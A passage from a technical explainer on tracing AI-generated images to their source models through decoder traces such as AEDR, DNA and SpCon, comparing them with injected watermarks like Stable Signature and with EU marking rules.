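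The first of those steps implies that a rival family's test wrongly accepts about 2.7% of FLUX.2's pictures on average. If no picture passed more than one rival's test, five rivals would cause a loss of 13.6 percentage points. The actual loss was 9.7 points, so some of FLUX.2's pictures pass more than one rival's test.

SDXL's loss of accuracy seems to come mostly from one other family. With five families in the list, SDXL's accuracy depended far more on which family was missing than any other family's did (a standard deviation of 2.8 points, against 1.5 or less). The family responsible is probably FLUX.1, whose AEDR test accepted 23% of SDXL's pictures in the earlier experiments. An investigator who adds a family should therefore check its test on pictures from every family already on the list.

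Classifiers need example pictures from the new model and usually more training. LIDA's database only partly avoids this, because in *Attribution as Retrieval*, Wang and colleagues adapted the network to the registered pictures over 100 rounds of training. The accuracy they report is therefore for a network that has already learned from the new generator.

### A new backbone with an old autoencoder

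When developers fine-tune or replace a backbone but keep the autoencoder, a test for the model family should work on the new version from the day of release. Identifying the version is harder. SpCon, which uses only the autoencoder, barely separated Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium from 3.5-large, whose autoencoder files are identical. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang et al.) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for this pair, where guessing would give 0.5. The turbo version was easier to tell apart, with AUROCs of 0.68 against medium and 0.73 against large, perhaps because it generates images in 4 steps without guidance.

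NPC can distinguish such models only if the investigator has listed them all, because it assigns every picture from an unlisted variant to a listed one. Suppose three listed variants have prediction errors of 0.100, 0.120 and 0.110 on a picture that the first of them made. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 1.22 and 0, so NPC chooses the first. Now suppose an unlisted variant made the picture and all three predict it much worse, with errors of 0.400, 0.420 and 0.410. The normalised errors are again −1.22, 1.22 and 0, so NPC chooses the first variant with the same score, and the investigator cannot detect the mistake from that score.

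DNA's family stage correctly identified 98.76% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1, and it should do about as well on a new variant with the same autoencoder. Nearly all of the variant's pictures would then reach NPC, which would label them as an older version.

Wang and colleagues state in *DNA* that unlisted variants are outside the method's scope, and they assume that an investigator can list the relevant public models. They also note that public model hubs host many models fine-tuned or distilled from a few base models, which makes a complete list hard to keep. The raw errors could help detect an unlisted variant, since 0.400 is far above 0.100. But they also depend on how difficult the picture is, and a variant only slightly different from a listed one would have nearly the same errors. Without a complete list, an investigator can safely report the family but should describe the variant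 only as the closest match among those tested.

### A new closed model

For a closed model, outsiders have to rely on classifiers trained on example pictures, and they need new examples whenever the model changes.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests four recent commercial models: GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 and Grok Imagine Image 2.0. The researchers requested one 1024 by 1024 pixel image from each model for each of 197 subjects. They trained classifiers from scratch on 157 subjects and tested them on the other 40. The classifiers identified the source model well from texture, both among these four models and among eight after the researchers added four open models.

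The result suggests that commercial models still leave distinctive traces in 2026, but the closed-set test was small. The four-model task had only 160 validation pictures, so each one counts for 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also used one setting per service, such as "high" quality for GPT-Image and "medium" for Grok. The classifier could have learned traces of those settings, which would be absent from pictures customers made with other settings.

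*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) addresses the part this test leaves out by trying to distinguish DALL-E 3 pictures from those made by generators missing from the training data. It uses unlabelled pictures from the internet to make the classifier more reliable. The paper describes itself as the first academic study of this problem. That description is generous, because Nguyen and colleagues had already tested open-set attribution on pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Firefly.

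A company can also replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name. The classifier's old examples then no longer represent the service. An investigator can check for this by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and testing whether the classifier still attributes the new pictures to the service.

### When few pictures come from the model

A detector that accepts 96.8% of the pictures from the model under test and 2% of all others would be 97.4% accurate in a test with equal numbers of both. That is close to DNA's average of 97.76% in yes-or-no tests.

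Suppose an investigator runs the detector on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 (1%) come from the model. The detector accepts about 97 of those, but also 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 pictures. Only about a third of the roughly 295 matches are correct.

Lowering the false positive rate helps more than raising the hit rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten false matches, and nine matches in ten would be right. But a test with 500 pictures from other sources cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the detector wrongly matched none of them, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 500 pictures (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 0.6%, the investigator would get 59 false matches, and 38% of all matches would be wrong.

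The false positive rate also depends on what the other pictures are. AEDR's test for FLUX.1 accepted 99% of FLUX.1's pictures, 5% of photographs and 23% of SDXL's pictures. If 100 pictures from FLUX.1 were mixed with 9,900 photographs, about one in six of the pictures the test accepted would be from FLUX.1. If the 9,900 were from SDXL instead, the share would be about one in 24.

The joint rule does not remove the problem. If all 9,900 pictures came from sources like the unknown ones in DNA-30K, the rule would still assign 624 of them (6.3%) to a model family.

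### Who has run the tests

AEDR, DNA and SpCon come from one research group, and all five people who wrote the AEDR paper also worked on the other two. The group built DNA-30K, chose the joint rule and ran the rival methods itself. It then tested SpCon on DNA-30K too. AEDR's good results in those tests come from the same captions and many of the same models, so they are not separate evidence about other kinds of prompt.

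Running another group's method can also require guesswork when some of its code is unpublished. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues left out self-descriptions because that method's developers had not published the training code for open-set attribution. The figures for self-descriptions in *DNA* therefore probably rest on that paper's own reconstruction of the step.

The test by Zhao and colleagues independently supports AEDR's ratio, but only in comparisons with photographs, and it did not cover the joint rule or NPC. Other teams could check those with modest effort, because the code for AEDR and DNA and the weights of all 24 models are public.

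## Compression, resizing and deliberate alteration

Most of the accuracies above are for unaltered pictures. Pictures posted online are usually compressed at least once, and often resized as well. Both changes damage the decoder's trace, because it lies largely in fine detail and depends on the decoder's pixel grid.

### What ordinary edits do to the trace

JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result. Finer patterns mostly have larger divisors, because people notice errors in them less. At quality 75, the usual divisor for brightness is 6 for one of the coarsest patterns and 50 for the finest. A coarse pattern of strength 20 becomes 3 after division and rounding, and JPEG restores it as 18. The finest pattern at the same strength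 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, so it disappears.

The finest pattern at strength 20 changes a pixel by at most five of 256 brightness levels. Detectors often measure differences no larger than this. For example, LatentTracer's search on Stable Diffusion 2-base leaves an error of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical difference of 2.5 levels.

In *SEED* (2026), a benchmark for tracing successive edits to pictures of faces, every method lost accuracy as compression grew stronger. The paper attributes this to the loss of fine detail. Random noise also lowered every method's accuracy, because it disturbs nearly all frequencies at once.

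Resizing misaligns the cells in which a decoder builds a picture. A decoder that enlarges by a factor of 8 uses cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Shrinking the picture to seven eighths of its width and height reduces each cell to 7 by 7 pixels, so the cells no longer line up with those the decoder produces. Cropping a few pixels from the left edge keeps the cells the same size but shifts where they start.

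Mirroring a picture keeps every pixel value, but in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues found that flipping pictures horizontally, vertically or both ways cut AEDR's average AUROC from 0.997 to 0.603. A decoder's weights are not symmetrical, so it probably reproduces a mirror image of its own texture less well. AEDR's AUROC stayed above 0.93 under changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which leave every pixel in place.

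### From one pair of models to seven

In an early robustness test, Wang and colleagues altered pictures from Stable Diffusion 2-base and 1.5 and checked whether LatentTracer could still tell the two models' pictures apart. Accuracy was 98.0% on unaltered pictures, 95.2% at JPEG quality 90, 90.8% at quality 70 and 89.3% at quality 50. It was about 80% with the strongest noise, blur and contrast changes. They concluded that the method works as long as the altered picture still looks good.

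That pair was one of the easiest in the paper. LatentTracer's test for 2-base wrongly accepted none of 1.5's unaltered pictures. If it also rejected all of 1.5's pictures at quality 70, the 90.8% accuracy means it missed about 18% of 2-base's own pictures. The paper lists cropping among the edits it covers but gives no figures for cropping or resizing.

The later test covered seven models and applied each edit to every picture, whatever its source. LatentTracer's average AUROC at JPEG quality 75 was 0.628. Compression only partly explains this low score, since LatentTracer had already done poorly on unaltered pictures from five of the seven models.

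AEDR's AUROC was 0.997 on unaltered images. JPEG compression lowered it to 0.950 at quality 90, 0.873 at quality 75 and 0.819 at quality 60. Shrinking the images lowered it much more, to 0.602 at seven eighths of their original width and height and 0.546 at three quarters. Random guessing would give 0.5.

### Why the family test fails when the ranking survives

An AUROC of 0.873 means that a model's own pictures still tend to score better than other pictures after compression. But the same compression made DNA's family stage, which runs one AEDR test for each of six families, much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues compressed test pictures from the Stable Diffusion 2 family at quality 75 in the *DNA* paper, the share assigned to the right family fell from 97.75% to 9.55%.

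The AUROC compares compressed pictures with one another and needs no threshold, whereas DNA tests each compressed picture against a threshold that the investigator set using 100 unaltered pictures.

AEDR's ratio is about 1 for a belonging picture and 1 + g/e for any other, where e is the autoencoder's usual error and g is the detail that the decoder cannot produce. If e is 1 and another source's picture has a g of 2, the ratios are 1 and 3, and a threshold of 1.2 separates them. Now suppose that compression adds to each picture 1 unit of block edges and similar damage that the decoder cannot produce either. The ratios become 2 and 4. The belonging picture still has the lower ratio, but both ratios are now above the threshold, so the test rejects both pictures.

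A threshold of 2.5 would work for these compressed pictures, but it would also accept unaltered pictures from other sources with ratios between 1.2 and 2.5. A single threshold therefore cannot work well for both compressed and unaltered pictures. The 0.873 is an average over seven models and may not be close to the value for Stable Diffusion 2.

DNA labels a picture "unknown" if it fails all six tests, the same label a photograph or a picture from an unlisted model should get. For a compressed picture, this label is almost no evidence that a listed family didn't produce it.

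NPC, the stage that identifies the variant, was much less affected. Given the right family, it chose the right variant for 82.05% of the compressed pictures, down from 98.55% before compression. NPC ranks the candidates against one another, so a change that raises all their errors equally does not alter the ranking. Cozzolino and colleagues found that part of the backbone's trace also lies at low and middle frequencies, which JPEG mostly preserves.

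### DNA-R, a repair for compressed pictures

Wang and colleagues added an optional extension, DNA-R, which changes how the family stage handles JPEG files:

1. A pretrained network called Prompt-CIR tries to restore the detail that compression removed.
2. The same six AEDR tests run on the restored picture.
3. If all six reject it, an extra test for Stable Diffusion 2 examines the original JPEG. It takes AEDR's two reconstruction errors and the picture's homogeneity, and measures how typical they are of 100 Stable Diffusion 2 pictures compressed at quality 75.
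4. If the picture passes, NPC chooses the variant from the compressed version, as before.

The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 2 pictures that each version identified correctly. For each platform, the researchers uploaded and downloaded 100 randomly selected pictures.

| Test pictures | DNA, family | DNA-R, family | DNA, family and variant | DNA-R, family and variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
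| Unaltered | 97.75% | 97.75% | 96.40% | 96.40% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.55% | 90.60% | 9.15% | 75.35% |
| Facebook | 55% | 85% | 55% | 84% |
| Telegram | 20% | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| WeChat | 8% | 68% | 6% | 55% |

With only 100 pictures, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way for a result of 55% and about five for a result of 92%. The difference between Facebook and Telegram under DNA-R could be due to chance, but WeChat is clearly harder than either.

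The simulated JPEG result may be too optimistic, because the extra test was trained on images compressed at the same quality. It did not have this advantage in the platform trials. DNA-R also has an extra test for only one of the six families, and Wang and colleagues leave the others for later work.

The repair slightly increased false matches. DNA-R wrongly assigned 10 out of 500 pictures from other known models, up from 4, and wrongly accepted 1 out of 100 photographs, up from 0. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, so this test cannot show that DNA-R is safe to use on large collections of photographs.

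Without the repair, DNA did worse on compressed pictures than methods it had easily outperformed on unaltered ones. Forensic self-descriptions, which record how neighbouring pixels relate, identified the right family for 44.9% of the pictures at quality 75.

### SpCon: comparing the two passes band by band

SpCon, the same group's later method, also uses two passes through the autoencoder. It keeps a separate comparison for each colour and frequency band, whereas AEDR reduces everything to one ratio:

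1. Resize the picture to the model's usual size, which gives x₀. Pass it through the autoencoder twice to get x₁ and x₂, always using the most likely latent.
2. Subtract to get two residuals, r₁ = x₁ − x₀ and r₂ = x₂ − x₁.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each residual in red, green and blue. Divide the frequencies into 16 rings, from broad structure to fine texture, and add up the energy in each ring.
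4. For each colour k and ring b, compute z = ln B(r₁) − ln B(r₂), where B is the energy of the residual in that colour and ring. This gives 3 × 16 = 48 numbers.
5. Compare the 48 numbers with those of reference pictures from known sources.

A positive z means the residual in that band shrank between passes. With a single band and all colours summed, z would be the logarithm of AEDR's ratio before the homogeneity correction. Under SDXL's autoencoder, the residuals of Stable Diffusion 1's images shrink strongly at low and middle frequencies, while z is more even across bands for SDXL's own images.

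Ratios computed in separate bands can be more stable than one overall ratio. Suppose a picture's first residual has an energy of 8 in the low band and 2 in the high band, and its second has 4 and 2. The overall ratio is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. If an edit cuts both low-band energies to a quarter, they become 2 and 1, and the overall ratio falls to 4/3 ≈ 1.33, but the ratios within the low and high bands are still 2 and 1.

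This cancellation is exact only when the edit changes both residuals by the same factor. JPEG damage probably affects r₁ more, because x₁ has already passed through the decoder once. SpCon therefore also learns what altered images look like.

For each source, Wang and colleagues take 100 reference pictures and prepare seven versions of each. One is unaltered, and each of the others has one medium-strength change, which is JPEG compression, noise, blur, extra brightness, a slight rotation or a reduction in size. They fit one multivariate Student-t distribution to the 48 numbers in each version. This distribution resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, so a few unusual numbers count less against a source.

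The fit also describes how the 48 numbers vary together. That means estimating 1,176 variances and covariances from only 100 pictures, so the researchers use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. Ignoring the correlations between bands lowered the average AUROC of SpCon's strongest version from 0.966 to 0.920.

SpCon never has to work out which edit a suspect picture has undergone. It averages the densities of the seven fitted distributions at the picture's 48 numbers and takes the logarithm. Call the result L₊ for the model under test and L₋ for a corresponding average over other sources. The score depends on which reference pictures the investigator has:

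- Target-only: the investigator has pictures from the model under test and nothing else. The score is L₊.
- External-reference: the investigator also has pictures from sources that are not in the test, by default the generator Kandinsky 3 and ImageNet photographs. The score is L₊ − L₋.
- Known-reference: the investigator has pictures from every competing source in the test. The score is again L₊ − L₋.

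The known-reference version has a large advantage because it has learned what each competitor's images look like. The external-reference version gives a better idea of how SpCon would handle an unlisted generator.

### Results over 35 conditions

Wang and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each of seven models, plus 500 COCO photographs as an eighth source. They used 35 conditions, consisting of unaltered pictures and 34 kinds of single edit. SpCon was trained on only seven of these conditions. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models for selected conditions, and the last row covers all 35.

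| Condition | AEDR | SpCon, target-only | SpCon, external-reference | SpCon, known-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.950 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.981 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| Medium noise | 0.665 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.967 |
| Reduced to 7/8 | 0.602 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.989 |
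| Reduced to 5/8 | 0.522 | 0.701 | 0.938 | 0.900 |
| Flipped | 0.603 | 0.879 | 0.897 | 0.948 |
| Cropped to 7/8, then enlarged | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.899 | 0.933 |
| Cropped to 5/8, then enlarged | 0.509 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.754 |
| Average of all 35 | 0.815 | 0.879 | 0.940 | 0.965 |

SpCon's advantage is largest for edits that move pixels. Its target-only version does worse than AEDR on unaltered and lightly compressed pictures, so an investigator with no pictures from other sources would not always get better results by switching from AEDR.

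Some of the improvement could come from learning on altered pictures. To check, Wang and colleagues gave AEDR's single score the same reference pictures and the same kind of fitted distributions. In the external-reference setting, that score averaged an AUROC of 0.744 on edited pictures, compared with 0.939 for SpCon, so the separate bands account for most of the improvement.

The choice of training edits still matters. In another experiment, SpCon was trained on WebP compression, sharpening, contrast, saturation, flipping and cropping. The known-reference version's AUROC on the six edits left out of training was 0.877, compared with 0.955 for the usual selection. Training on edits such as sharpening and reduced saturation apparently does little to help SpCon handle noise or shrinking.

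### Three platforms and one fixed threshold

For a more realistic test, the researchers sent 100 pictures from each source through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat with default settings. They did not use any of these pictures to fit SpCon. The table averages the results over the three platforms and seven models. The third column gives the share of a model's own pictures that each method recognised. For this column, the researchers used the test scores to choose a threshold for each platform that let at most 1% of other pictures pass. For the last column, they set one threshold per model beforehand, using separate pictures that were either unaltered or had one of the six medium-strength edits.

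| Method | AUROC | Recognised, threshold chosen per platform | Recognised, one fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR | 0.903 | 24% | 16% |
| SpCon, target-only | 0.858 | 26% | 9% |
| SpCon, external-reference | 0.937 | 52% | 40% |
| SpCon, known-reference | 0.973 | 71% | 66% |

AEDR recognised only about a quarter of the pictures at a strict threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.903, because AUROC also counts thresholds that let through far too many false matches. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered AEDR's recognition rate by another eight percentage points. Only the last column applies to an investigator who does not know what has happened to a picture. There, even the strongest version of SpCon missed a third of the pictures, although it wrongly matched fewer than 1% of the others.

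Every method needed labelled images from the competing sources to set these thresholds. The 9% for the target-only version therefore depends on more information than an investigator in that setting would have.

Edits also make closely related decoders harder to tell apart. When Wang and colleagues had the known-reference version choose among the seven models, it was right for 99.8% of unaltered pictures and 87.2% of pictures from the platforms. Its most common mistake was to attribute Stable Diffusion 2's pictures to Stable Diffusion 1, which it did for 0.2% of the unaltered ones and 17.7% of those from the platforms. Stable Diffusion 2's decoder appears to be a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1's, so the details that distinguish them may be small enough for ordinary processing to remove.

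### Heavy cropping and several edits in a row

Cropping an image to the central five eighths of its width and height keeps 39% of its area. After the crops were enlarged to the original size, the external-reference version had an AUROC of 0.644, lower than the 0.679 of OCC-CLIP, a classifier that had done poorly in most other conditions. The known-reference version had an AUROC of 0.754, but its average precision was only 0.28, compared with 0.125 for random scoring.

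Several mild edits in a row can be worse than one strong edit. In a separate test with 100 pictures per source, the known-reference version had an average AUROC of 0.984 after one medium-strength edit, 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three. The target-only version was at chance after three. SpCon was trained on each edit separately but on none of the combinations.

The amount of visible change did not reliably predict how much performance fell. Brightening a picture and then compressing it changed the pixel values far more than shrinking and compressing it, yet the known-reference AUROC was 0.957 for the brightened pictures and 0.768 for the shrunken ones. Shrinking alone had hardly affected SpCon. Social platforms may also shrink and compress pictures, but the known-reference version scored 0.973 in the platform test, which suggests that their processing was milder than these combinations.

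### Deliberate alteration

Someone may also alter a picture on purpose to hide its source. Wang and colleagues tested the known-reference version of SpCon against simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The attackers altered 100 unedited pictures from each model under test, changing each colour value by no more than a set limit, which was at most eight of 256 levels. They did not alter the pictures from other sources.

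Attackers who had only public information had a limited effect. Even at the largest limit on the size of changes, the AUROC stayed above 0.94 and the average precision was about 0.76. An attacker who also had the auditor's fitted distributions reduced the AUROC to 0.31 with changes of at most one level, and to 0.15 at the largest limit. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model's own pictures usually scored worse than pictures from other sources.

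SpCon's resistance therefore depends partly on secrecy, and Wang and colleagues note that an auditor can keep the fitted distributions private. The test did not include attackers who could submit images to the detector and learn from the results.

The LatentTracer paper argued that evading its method would noticeably reduce a picture's quality, citing the effects of ordinary edits such as blur and noise. The SpCon experiment involved a different detector, but nobody would notice a change of one level in 256, so a picture with no visible damage may still have been tampered with.

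The attackers in this test only tried to make a model's own pictures look as though they came from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not test the reverse, altering a picture from another source so that it appears to come from the model.

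## What a match proves, and how it compares with an injected watermark

An investigator who finds that a picture fits a model's decoder usually wants to conclude that the model made the picture. The LatentTracer paper draws that conclusion for any model with an autoencoder of its own. If the decoder produced a picture, Wang and colleagues argue, the picture "must be the belonging" of the model. The full argument needs three premises:

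- The picture fits the decoder so well that the decoder must have produced its pixels.
- Only one model uses that decoder.
- The latent that went into the decoder came from that model's backbone.

The paper explicitly assumes that the model's autoencoder is unique. It can leave out the backbone because it treats every decoder output as the model's own.

### How strongly a good fit points to the decoder

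A match is stronger evidence when fewer images from other sources pass the same test. It multiplies the odds that the model made the image by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. When LatentTracer tested for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 2-base, its true positive rate was 96% and its false positive rate was 10.6%, so a match multiplies the odds that an image came from 1.4 rather than 2-base by about 9. When the alternative is a real image from LAION, the factor is about 48.

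A match is therefore much stronger evidence against a photograph than against another company's model. If few images in the collection come from the model, most matches can be wrong even with a factor of 48. For an untested generator, the factor is unknown.

### Who else uses the decoder

Official versions of a model often share a decoder, but an investigator can list those. Private copies are harder to count. *SWA-LDM* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people fine-tune latent diffusion models on their own pictures and exchange the results on sites such as Civitai and Tensor.Art. Developers normally keep the autoencoder frozen during such training, so the copies usually keep the original decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were made the same way, with 225,000 and 595,000 further training steps on version 1.2. A match with their decoder therefore points to an open-ended group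 of models.

The premise is safer for a company that built its own autoencoder and put it in a single model. But then only the company can run the test, and outsiders have to trust its claim that no other model uses the decoder.

Someone can also replace the decoder and keep the backbone. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned only the decoder of a latent diffusion model, which took one minute on a single GPU. With colour values from 0 to 1, the new decoder's pictures differed from the old one's by a mean squared error of about 0.001, roughly ten times the error that LatentTracer's search leaves on a model's own pictures. A test for the old decoder might therefore reject pictures from the altered model, although the search could remove part of this error by choosing another latent.

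The opposite mistake can happen when someone combines one model's backbone with a compatible decoder released for another, because the images will match the model that supplied the decoder.

### Photographs that a decoder has processed

An experiment in the LatentTracer paper tests the premise about the backbone, although Wang and colleagues ran it to see whether their method works with different kinds of autoencoder. They needed belonging images as complex as the real ones, so for each autoencoder they took 1,000 real images and passed them through it once. The resulting copies served as the belonging images, and the originals as the non-belonging ones.

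| Autoencoder | Source of the real pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's VAE | LAION | 98.2% |
| VQ-VAE, a quantised autoencoder | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% |
| ViT-VQGAN | ImageNet | 98.4% |

Each copy shows the same scene as its original, so neither subject nor complexity could have separated the two groups. The experiment used only the autoencoder, without a backbone, although the paper presents the last row as a result for autoregressive models, which build a latent piece by piece.

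The accuracy therefore measures whether a decoder processed a picture. A news photograph run through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would match Stable Diffusion, so a match does not prove that the scene was invented.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Fernandez and colleagues point out that editing methods built on Stable Diffusion work on latents and need the decoder to convert them back to pixels. The table lists the main cases.

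| What happened | What a decoder test should find |
|---|---|
| Someone passed a photograph through the autoencoder and changed nothing else | A match |
| A model edited a photograph and the editor kept the decoder's whole output | A match, including in areas that nobody meant to change |
| A model repainted one area and the editor pasted only that area into the photograph | A match in that area, and often none for the whole picture |
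| A latent diffusion upscaler enlarged a photograph | A match with the upscaler's decoder |
| One model generated a picture and another model's upscaler enlarged it | Probably a match with the upscaler only, because its decoder wrote the final pixels |

A score for the whole picture can also miss a model's work when the model repainted only part of a photograph. Suppose the autoencoder's usual error is 1 and the untouched part of the photograph adds 2 on the first pass. If the model repainted 27% of the area, AEDR's first error is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46 and its second is 1. The ratio of 2.46 is above a threshold of 1.2, so the test rejects the picture. Scoring small patches separately could reveal the repainted area, but each patch's score is noisier because it averages over fewer pixels.

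An investigator needs evidence of the backbone to tell a re-encoded photograph from a generated picture. NPC cannot supply it because it assigns a variant to every picture. The detector that Cozzolino and colleagues trained is more useful, since it still classified nearly all photographs as real after they had passed through the autoencoder alone. A picture that matches a decoder but that such a detector classifies as real may well be a processed photograph. The finding comes from one detector and the Stable Diffusion family, so this combination of results is a reason to investigate further and far from proof.

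### How Stable Signature sets its error rate in advance

Injected watermarks answer some of these problems. Stable Signature, the method for which Fernandez and colleagues altered the decoder, hides a string of 48 bits in every picture a model makes:

1. Train two networks together. One hides a message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, reads it back after cropping, compression and similar edits. Then discard the network that hides messages.
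2. Choose a random 48-bit signature.
3. Pass ordinary pictures through the model's encoder and decoder, and adjust the decoder until the extractor reads the signature in its output. A second term in the loss keeps the output close to that of the original decoder.
4. Run the extractor on a suspect picture and count how many of the 48 bits agree with the signature.

In an unmarked picture, each bit should agree with probability ½, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 41 of 48 agree is

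Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, for k from 41 to 48,

which is about 3 in 10 million. The developer can thus choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. The formula holds only if the bits are independent and unbiased. The extractor's raw output was neither, so Fernandez and colleagues added a correction step.

Natural traces have no such formula, so an investigator has to estimate the rate by counting mistakes on pictures from other sources.

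At a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unaltered pictures. It detected 84% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. SpCon does far worse, even with milder cropping.

Fernandez and colleagues also compared their method with a passive detector that identified half of generated pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. On a platform that receives a billion pictures a day, it would wrongly flag about 10 million a day. That detector separated real pictures from generated ones, which is a different task from testing whether a picture came from one particular decoder. NPC can trace listed versions of one model, so the paper's statement that passive methods cannot do this is out of date.

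### Naming the user

A developer can give each customer a copy of the model with its own signature. More signatures mean more chances of an accidental match, so the number of bits required for a match has to rise. With 1,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues required 44 matching bits to keep the overall false positive rate below one in a million.

"The Stable Signature: Rooting Watermarks in Latent Diffusion Models" tested an injected watermark on 1,000 copies of a model, each marked with a different customer's signature, and generated 100 pictures with each copy. To simulate a larger service, it added unused signatures to the list of possible matches. With 100,000 signatures, the test identified the right customer for 98% of unaltered pictures and 40% of pictures after several edits combined, and it never named the wrong customer. A natural watermark can't identify the customer, because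 everyone who runs the same weights leaves the same trace.

A Stable Signature mark still does not show that a model generated the picture. Step 3 re-encodes existing pictures until the mark is readable, so a customer's copy should also mark a photograph that the customer passes through it. In an inpainting test where only the repainted area came from the marked decoder, the extractor read 89% of the bits correctly, or about 43 of 48.

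SWA-LDM puts its mark in the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does, and does not change the model's weights. A photograph that has only passed through the autoencoder did not start from such noise, so it should carry no mark. A match is therefore closer to evidence that the backbone helped produce the image.

Many earlier methods that inject a mark into the starting noise use the same pattern for all of one user's pictures. Yang and colleagues showed that an outsider who can only send prompts to a service can detect such a mark by comparing the service's pictures with those of the open model it was built from. SWA-LDM shuffles the mark differently for each picture, using a seed taken from some channels of the starting noise. To read the mark, the owner encodes the picture, runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, recovers the seed and undoes the shuffling. This takes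 many runs of the diffusion backbone, while AEDR, which needs no injected mark, takes only two passes through the autoencoder.

### Quality, cooperation and pictures already in circulation

Natural traces don't reduce image quality, because nobody changes the picture. The LatentTracer paper overstates this advantage. It compares methods by FID, which measures how far the statistics of one set of pictures are from those of another. It lists 19.6 for Stable Signature and 0 for LatentTracer, and describes the figure as the distance between marked and unmarked pictures.

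In the Stable Signature paper, however, 19.6 is the marked model's ordinary quality score. The unmarked model scored 19.9, and lower is better, so the mark did not reduce quality on this measure. It does change individual pictures, but Fernandez and colleagues found that the decoder learned to put the changes in textured areas, where people rarely notice them.

The greater drawback of an injected mark is that it needs the developer's cooperation. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues note that injecting a mark requires control over a model's weights or its sampling, and that such methods cannot trace models that never had a mark. Publishing the weights weakens that control, because users of an open model draw their own starting noise and need not include a mark in it. Stable Diffusion's original release added its mark after generation, in a line of code that users could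 switch off. A mark in the decoder's weights is harder to remove. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to train it away, the images developed visible flaws before the mark had weakened much.

An investigator can test for a natural trace years after a picture appeared, as long as a copy of the autoencoder survives. This is the main reason to use natural traces for pictures already in circulation. But for a closed model, only the developer can run the test.

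### Forgery

A public decoder has no secret key, so anyone can check a picture against it without asking the developer. Anyone can also add the decoder's trace to a photograph by passing the photograph through the autoencoder once. A match with a public decoder is therefore weak evidence in a dispute where somebody would gain from a false match. A private autoencoder offers more protection, but a customer may still get its trace onto a photograph by asking the service to edit it.

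The security of an injected watermark depends on keeping its extractor secret. Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the extractor could write another customer's signature into an unmarked picture. The picture would then be falsely attributed to a particular person, whereas a forged natural trace would falsely attribute it only to a model.

Secrecy does not prevent removal of the signature. The developers had built the marked model from the public autoencoder that open models use, and passing a marked picture through that original autoencoder erased the signature with little visible damage. Doing so should also leave the public decoder's natural trace in the picture, so an investigator who finds no signature may still find signs of processing.

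### What the EU rules accept

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to make their outputs "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Detecting outputs without a mark could at best meet the requirement that they be detectable. The obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

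The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how providers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. For images, it asks for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A provider may use a different marking technique, or only one, if it can prove equal performance, but it must still use a marking technique.

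The Code mentions two other tools that are easy to confuse with each other:

- Fingerprinting, in the Code's sense, means storing a compact description of each output and looking up suspect pictures in the store. This is a third meaning of the word, beside natural traces and embedded marks. The Code makes it optional and says that it is not sufficient alone.
- Forensic detection means detection that needs no prior mark. The glossary's example is a method that captures "some intrinsic signal signature" in AI-generated content, which describes a natural watermark. Providers may offer it as an optional extra for pictures that have lost their marks.

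When the Commission published the Code, it considered forensic detection not "mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. Providers that use it may limit the results to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Where technically feasible, they must tell users that a result is based on forensic detection.

Natural traces still fall short of the Code's robustness requirements. The Code lists mirroring, cropping, rescaling and rotation among the ordinary operations that a provider's solution should survive, and AEDR's ranking falls close to chance after several of them. SpCon, which appeared five months after the Code, does much better but still misses many pictures that have passed through social platforms.

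### What California accepts

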